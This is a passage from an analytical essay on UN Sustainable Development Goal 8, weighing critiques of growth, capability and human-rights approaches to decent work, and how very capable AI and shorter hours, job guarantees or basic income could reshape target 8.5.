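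Workers also rarely have any power over voluntary codes. The ILO paper found that most AI ethics guidelines don't mention international labour standards. The Partnership on AI asks companies to give affected workers real influence, but a company that adopts its guidelines can skip that part without consequences. German works councils, by contrast, have a legal right to negotiate. Korinek lists workers' representatives among those who can stop a company from choosing technology merely because it makes staff replaceable. To do that, they need a say before the company buys the technology, which a sustainability report published a year later can't give them.

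The goals have also lost the support of the government with the most influence over AI. On 4 March 2025 the American diplomat Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the goals, and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The United States hosts close to 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. American agencies are now unlikely to consider target 8.5 when they decide which AI research to fund.

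This doesn't rule out steering technology in the United States. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue for their proposals to American policymakers in terms of opportunity and prosperity, and a state government or a large hospital could adopt several of them without mentioning the UN. American companies also have to meet the conditions of customers abroad. A European hospital doesn't need the US government's approval to insist on software that nurses can overrule. But the goals were meant to be universal, and that claim is hard to maintain when the country where developers make many of the main design decisions has renounced them.

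Defenders of the goals can answer that a change in language is worth having. A union in Nairobi, a ministry in Berlin and a pension fund in Toronto can all refer to target 8.8 without first agreeing on a definition of fair treatment. That makes it easier to form a coalition, which may later win a law. A sceptic could have dismissed decent work as a slogan for much of the 27 years it took to get from Somavia's report to a convention on platforms.

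This is a reasonable defence, but the phrase became a treaty through the ILO's own procedure, in which unions took part. Without such a procedure, companies can use the same shared language to describe whatever they already planned to do.

Researchers could find out which use is more common by comparing companies that report on Goal 8 with similar companies that don't. They could ask staff at both whether anyone consulted them before the company introduced its last new system, whether they can overrule it, and whether the pace of work went up. If the answers were the same in both groups, reporting would have changed only the language companies use.

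## Whether growth and full employment are the right aims

Employers could fully comply with Goal 8 and still make working life worse if the goal is mistaken. Some critics object to economic growth, some think the goal is based on too narrow an idea of work, and others think people need rights instead of goals. Very capable AI also casts doubt on full employment as an aim, which most of these critics used to take for granted.

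### Growth as a goal

Target 8.1, as quoted on the website SDG Action, calls for continued growth in GDP per person "in accordance with national circumstances". For the least developed countries, it sets a minimum of 7% GDP growth a year, which would double their economies in about ten years.

*From "Decent work and economic growth" to "Sustainable work and economic degrowth"* (Kreinin and Aigner, 2021) classes seven of Goal 8's twelve targets as concerning growth and eight as concerning work, with some overlap. It counts only two as addressing whether work is decent: 8.7, on forced and child labour, and 8.8, on rights and safety. This is a little harsh, since target 8.5 also promises decent work and equal pay, but growth does take up much of the goal.

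In 2017 the labour scholar Frey asked whether the 2030 Agenda treats full employment and decent work as obligations of states or only as benefits of growth. If they are only benefits of growth, a minister can respond to a complaint about unsafe warehouses with a plan to raise GDP. Frey cites other researchers who thought the UN had confused goals with means, perhaps most seriously in Goals 8 and 9.

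Kreinin and Aigner want to drop growth as an aim altogether. They argue from "strong sustainability", the view that machines and skills cannot replace the natural resources an economy depends on, and they see no sign that the world can separate growth from environmental damage fast enough. They also cite an estimate that, if the poor keep benefiting from growth at the past rate, lifting everyone above $5 a day would take 207 years and require a world economy 175 times its 2015 size. Nobody can predict the poor's share of income two centuries ahead, so the estimate is more useful as an argument for redistribution than as a forecast.

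Kreinin and Aigner's replacement for Goal 8 keeps target 8.8 and adds measures such as people's free time, energy use per hour worked and the share of firms that are collectively run. The law firm that used AI to give its staff Fridays off would do well on free time. But many of the proposed indicators are new, and Kreinin and Aigner call the list a starting point.

They also want to measure how far each country depends on growth to keep people in work. The dependence comes from rising productivity:

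$$\text{jobs} = \frac{\text{output}}{\text{output per hour} \times \text{hours per job}}$$

If output per hour rises by 2% a year and output stays the same, either jobs or hours per worker have to fall by about 2% a year. With the same number of jobs, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 33 hours after ten years. If AI raised productivity by 7% a year, it would shrink to about 20.

### Whether AI inherits the economy's aims

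*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the case against growth to AI. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and his colleagues argue that the economy has to be aligned first. The most advanced AI is being built by companies that compete for profit in an economy devoted to growth, and neither profit nor growth is the same as human well-being. The paper concludes that developing very capable AI in such an economy means "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

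This argument combines two claims. One is that commercial incentives influence which systems companies build and how customers use them. Korinek and Stiglitz's work on steering technology supports this claim, and so does the rebound effect, in which efficiency leads to more consumption. For example, if AI cuts the energy a factory needs for each product by 20%, and the lower cost allows it to sell 50% more, its total energy use rises by 20%.

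The other claim is that an AI system would itself adopt growth as an aim. O'Neill and colleagues offer no experimental evidence for this. A drug company's pursuit of profit influences which medicines it develops without becoming an aim of the medicines themselves. The idea isn't absurd, since AI systems can learn aims that nobody intended, but developers don't train chatbots to maximise GDP.

O'Neill and colleagues' main remedy is "satisficing", or meeting several minimum requirements at once without pushing any one aim to the extreme. Their guide is the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's diagram of a space between unmet human needs and excessive pressure on the planet. As with the minimum standards for remote work, a gain on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. A warehouse system designed this way would keep pay, injuries and energy use within set limits, and would stop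 raising the pace once orders were going out on time.

That is a sensible way to design software, but it doesn't require an end to growth. A government can cap the energy that data centres use, or forbid a dangerous pace of development, while the economy grows. A different kind of ownership wouldn't end the race between developers either, since a non-profit laboratory may also hurry if it fears a rival. O'Neill and his co-authors partly answer this by suggesting that countries develop AI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

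### Why poor countries need growth

The best reply to critics of growth is that countries that have barely grown are too poor to pay for decent work, however they divide their income. Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026), an opinion article, cites the researcher Max Roser's observation that Madagascar's GDP per person is roughly what it was in 1950. If a country produces $600 per person a year, sharing it equally gives everyone $1.64 a day, with nothing left for hospitals or labour inspectors.

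Milanovic (2025), in *The Illusion of "Degrowth" in a Poor and Unequal World*, calculates what would happen if the world fixed its GDP at the current level. The figures are several years old, but they give a good idea of the scale. The median after-tax income in Western countries was about $14,600 a year, which was higher than the income of 90% of the world's people. Raising everyone below that level to it would take 2.7 times the available GDP. With GDP fixed, everyone could have only the world's average income, about $5,500. The richest 27% would then have to lose almost two-thirds of their income on average.

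A reply on the website Resilience objects that degrowth aims to reduce the use of energy and resources, not GDP. That answers part of the criticism, because Milanovic's example fixes GDP and then makes all incomes equal, which few supporters of degrowth have proposed. But the reply doesn't show how rich countries could cut their use of energy and materials as much as degrowth requires without losing much income. Milanovic would instead tax the goods and services that cause the most emissions.

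The two sides disagree less about poor countries than their slogans suggest. Kreinin and Aigner accept that meeting people's needs there may involve GDP growth for a time. The Guardian's *We economists have done the maths* (2026) calls growth "a doomed strategy" in its headline, but concedes that many low-income countries still need it to build schools and hospitals and create decent jobs. Target 8.1 sets a numerical minimum for growth only in the least developed countries.

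Growth alone isn't enough even there. The German development bank KfW (2025) observes that economic growth has not created enough jobs and that informal employment has hardly changed in a decade. Olivier De Schutter, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty until April 2026, wrote in Globalnyt (2025) that the number of people in poverty, around 3.5 billion, has barely changed since 1990. But the world's population has grown from about 5.3 billion to 8.2 billion since then, so the share in poverty has fallen from about two-thirds to 43%.

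Growth is a necessary means to other ends in poor countries, but it is a weak reason to approve of a technology in rich ones. If an AI tool raised output by 1% in Malawi, the extra income could pay for things people urgently need. The same gain in Switzerland might do little for anyone's working life, and an assessor would have to find out who received it.

### Capabilities and sustainable work

If governments took growth out of Goal 8, they would still have to decide what makes work good. *Sustainable work* (Herzog and Zimmermann, 2025) compares three approaches. The preference-based approach judges an economy by how well it gives people what they choose. The needs-based approach treats work as a means of meeting everyone's needs fairly while preserving the Earth's ecosystem. The capability approach, from the economist Amartya Sen, concerns what people are really able to do and be, and allows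 for work that is valuable in itself.

A translator who used to write her own translations might now correct an AI system's drafts at home for the same income. If she accepted the change, an assessor who looks only at preferences would find nothing wrong. Her pay would still cover food and rent, so the work would meet her basic needs. On the capability approach, it also matters whether she had an acceptable alternative, whether she can still develop her skill and whether she had any say in how her client uses the system. These questions help an assessor avoid mistaking resignation for satisfaction. That is a risk with Latif's survey of Kenyan freelancers, whose local alternatives were poor.

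Herzog and Zimmermann favour the capability approach and use it to define "sustainable work", a term the UN Development Programme introduced in 2015, the year of the goals. They set four requirements:

- Work should be good for both workers and the environment. Building energy-efficient houses on open land, for example, can save energy but destroy habitats.
- "Work" should include unpaid and informal work, which Goal 8's feminist critics also want.
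- Assessors should consider people elsewhere, such as workers in the supply chain and residents near a factory.
- Anyone who sets a standard should state the values behind it.

These requirements can conflict, and Herzog and Zimmermann doubt that indicators can settle the conflicts, because statisticians make value judgements when they design the indicators. For example, the ILO's labour rights score gives little extra weight to killings, but readers can't tell this from the final number.

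Herzog and Zimmermann would have the people affected decide instead. In a dispute over a polluting factory on the coast, that means its workers and the people who fish nearby, with environmental groups speaking for animals and ecosystems. Ordinary negotiations between unions and employers would leave some of these people out. Herzog and Zimmermann acknowledge that workplace democracy would too, because a firm run by its workers can still harm outsiders. Such a firm may also struggle against competitors that pursue only efficiency. They therefore want regulation and democratic decisions at higher levels as well, but they leave open how this could work globally.

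Supporters of decent work can reply that it already includes a say for workers, since the ILO's definition mentions the freedom "to organize and to participate in decisions that affect their lives". Decent work is also specific enough to put into a convention, whereas labour inspectors could not enforce Herzog and Zimmermann's sustainable work, which covers any activity that helps people and other species to flourish, now or in the future. Strunk (2025), in *Degrowth and decent work*, widens the subject further by objecting that capitalist societies undervalue leisure and play.

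The two standards work best together. A convention can guarantee the translator prompt payment and a safe pace of work, and the capability approach gives her and her colleagues a way to argue that these guarantees are no longer enough.

### Human rights in place of goals

In *The SDG on Decent Work* (2015), MacNaughton and Frey welcomed Goal 8 as an improvement on the Millennium Development Goals, but found its link between decent work and growth "disturbing". They thought the right to decent work matters most during economic downturns and in regions without growth. An American government programme employed more than 8.5 million people during the depression of the 1930s, and in 2015 Indian law offered rural households 100 days of employment a year.

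MacNaughton and Frey propose instead a goal for full employment and decent work that does not mention growth and is based on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966. Articles 6 to 9 of the covenant cover the right to work, fair working conditions, unions and social security, which MacNaughton and Frey match to the ILO's four objectives. States that ratify the covenant take on legal duties, and a UN committee reviews whether they fulfil them.

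A right belongs to each person, but progress on a goal is usually measured as an average. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, and informal employment falls from 50% to 40%. Among the 500,000 workers from one ethnic minority, it rises from 60% to 70% because a government hiring program rejects their qualifications. Although the country has made excellent progress on indicator 8.3.1, the minority workers could still object to discrimination under the covenant.

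Target 8.5 does call for decent work "for all", and governments pledged in the 2030 Agenda to leave no one behind. Separate statistics for the minority would reveal the problem, but the goals provide no remedy. A rejected applicant with a legal right could ask a court to order the government to correct the program and reconsider her application.

Rights have limits as a standard too. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights lets governments realise these rights progressively, within their available resources, so a poor country can take years to fulfil them. The right to work doesn't entitle anyone to keep a particular job, so a clerk whose employer replaces her with software may have no claim if the employer followed the law. The covenant also binds only states that have ratified it, and the United States has not.

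Frey sees some connection between rights and goals. She contrasts the International Organisation of Employers' business approach with the ITUC's advocacy of a human right to decent work, and concludes that the ambiguity of Goal 8 helps both sides. Human rights bodies can use it to hold governments to account, and employers can use it to present growth as the way to decent work. In practice, a union could cite target 8.8 in a campaign and the covenant in court.

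### Forecasts of very capable AI

All these standards give paid work a large place, but AI may make much of it unnecessary. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for major AI advances much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

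Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Most of their simple projections now have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

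In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Evidently, a single new estimate about one company can move these forecasts a long way. Lifland and his co-authors admit that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusions.

Other forecasts give later dates, but those dates have also moved earlier. O'Neill and colleagues report that the typical forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020 and had moved to 2032 by April 2026. In a 2023 survey, computer scientists gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. AI has improved so much since then that the survey is now of little use as a guide to timing.

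AI that can do all white-collar work won't immediately replace everyone who does it. Employers have to buy and test the systems first, laws may require a person to sign a document, and some customers will want to talk to a person. Builders and nurses also do physical work, which AI can't do without capable robots. American payroll data up to mid-2026 showed no widespread job losses. But the deadline for target 8.5 is 2030, and even a 35% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 is high enough for governments to plan for it now.

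### What target 8.5 would mean

Economists usually take full employment to mean that nearly everyone who wants a job can find one. Target 8.5 also calls for employment to be productive, and with very capable AI a country could meet one aim without the other. A government could keep a million clerks in their jobs by banning software that does the same work better and costs less, but their employment would be productive only in a limited sense.

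Suppose a country has 10 million workers who each work 40 hours a week for $1,000. AI takes over 40% of the hours, and total output stays the same. Firms save $4 billion a week in wages and spend $1 billion of it on AI systems. If the government collects the remaining $3 billion, or requires firms to share it, the country could respond in three ways:

| | Guarding jobs | Sharing income | Shortening hours |
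|---|---|---|---|
| People in paid work | 10 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Weekly hours per worker | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Weekly income | $1,000 for 6 million, $750 for 4 million | $1,000 for 6 million, $750 for 4 million | $900 for everyone |
| What the 4 million do | Publicly funded work | Whatever they choose | Share the remaining work |

The first column assumes a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who needs it. O'Neill and colleagues prefer this to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no duty to work, because they fear a basic income would create a "meaning vacuum". The new jobs could be in education, mental health support or environmental restoration, which markets tend to underpay. Finding useful work for 4 million people and organising it well would be difficult. If officials invented pointless tasks, the government could report full employment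 while wasting people's time.

Sharing income gives people more freedom, and it would still be possible if AI could do every job. O'Neill and colleagues worry about a meaning vacuum, though they point out that many retired people find purpose in community, learning and care, which weakens that worry. But retired people usually have friends of the same age with free time, and a 30-year-old who has never had a job might find it harder to build a life with purpose.

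Power is a more serious problem. Workers can strike if an employer treats them badly, but people who live on a public payment have no labour to withdraw if a government cuts that payment. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that redistributing income does not remove differences in wealth, and therefore in power. Giving the public a share in the companies that own the AI would help, because people would have a legal claim to part of the profits.

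Shorter hours spread both work and free time most evenly. They suit a period when AI does part of most jobs, such as four of a lawyer's ten tasks. They are less useful if AI takes over whole occupations, because a redundant translator can't take over two days of a surgeon's week. If AI could do everything, there would be no hours left to share. For shorter hours to work, hourly pay also has to rise. In the example, 24 hours at the old rate of $25 would bring in only $600, so the rate has to rise to $37.50.

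The official indicators would measure the choice poorly. People who live on a basic income and don't look for a job are outside the labour force, so unemployment in the second column could be zero even though two-fifths of the former workers had no job. That might be a good outcome if they had chosen it and could live well. Kreinin and Aigner suggest measuring how many people without a job have social security, which would help distinguish freedom from hardship.

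Who owns the AI matters as much as which response a government chooses. If the systems in the example cost $3.5 billion a week and the money went to companies abroad, only $0.5 billion would remain, or $125 a week for each of the 4 million. A poor country that loses call centres and back-office work to foreign software could be in this position. A ban on dismissals would not help its informal workers, who have no contracts. The country would need a share of profits made elsewhere, but neither target 8.5 nor target 10.4 commits any government to provide one.

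### After 2030

The goals expire at the end of 2030, and governments have not agreed on what will follow them. In the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024 along with the Global Digital Compact, they invited the High-level Political Forum to consider the question in September 2027.

The least disruptive option is to extend the goals to 2050, as researchers including Vinuesa proposed in *Nature* in 2024. This would preserve the statistics and the shared vocabulary, but Goal 8 would still combine growth with decent work unless governments also rewrote its targets. MacNaughton and Frey propose separating the two, while Kreinin and Aigner propose removing growth from the goal.

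A critique of growth has also reached the UN. De Schutter prepared a *Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* over 18 months, with contributions from more than 400 governments, unions, academics and other participants, according to Third World Network. It attacks "growthism", the belief that no progress is possible without growth. The University of Reading, which helped to write it, says it contains 80 policy measures. De Schutter's successor presented it to the Human Rights Council in June 2026. The roadmap offers governments policies rather than new draft goals, but negotiators could take targets from it.

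They would also have to decide what to promise if employers need far fewer people. A target of "decent work or a decent income for all" would still make sense, but a government could meet it by paying people to stay at home while leaving conditions in its warehouses unchanged. Separate targets for everyone's income and for the conditions of anyone who works would prevent this.
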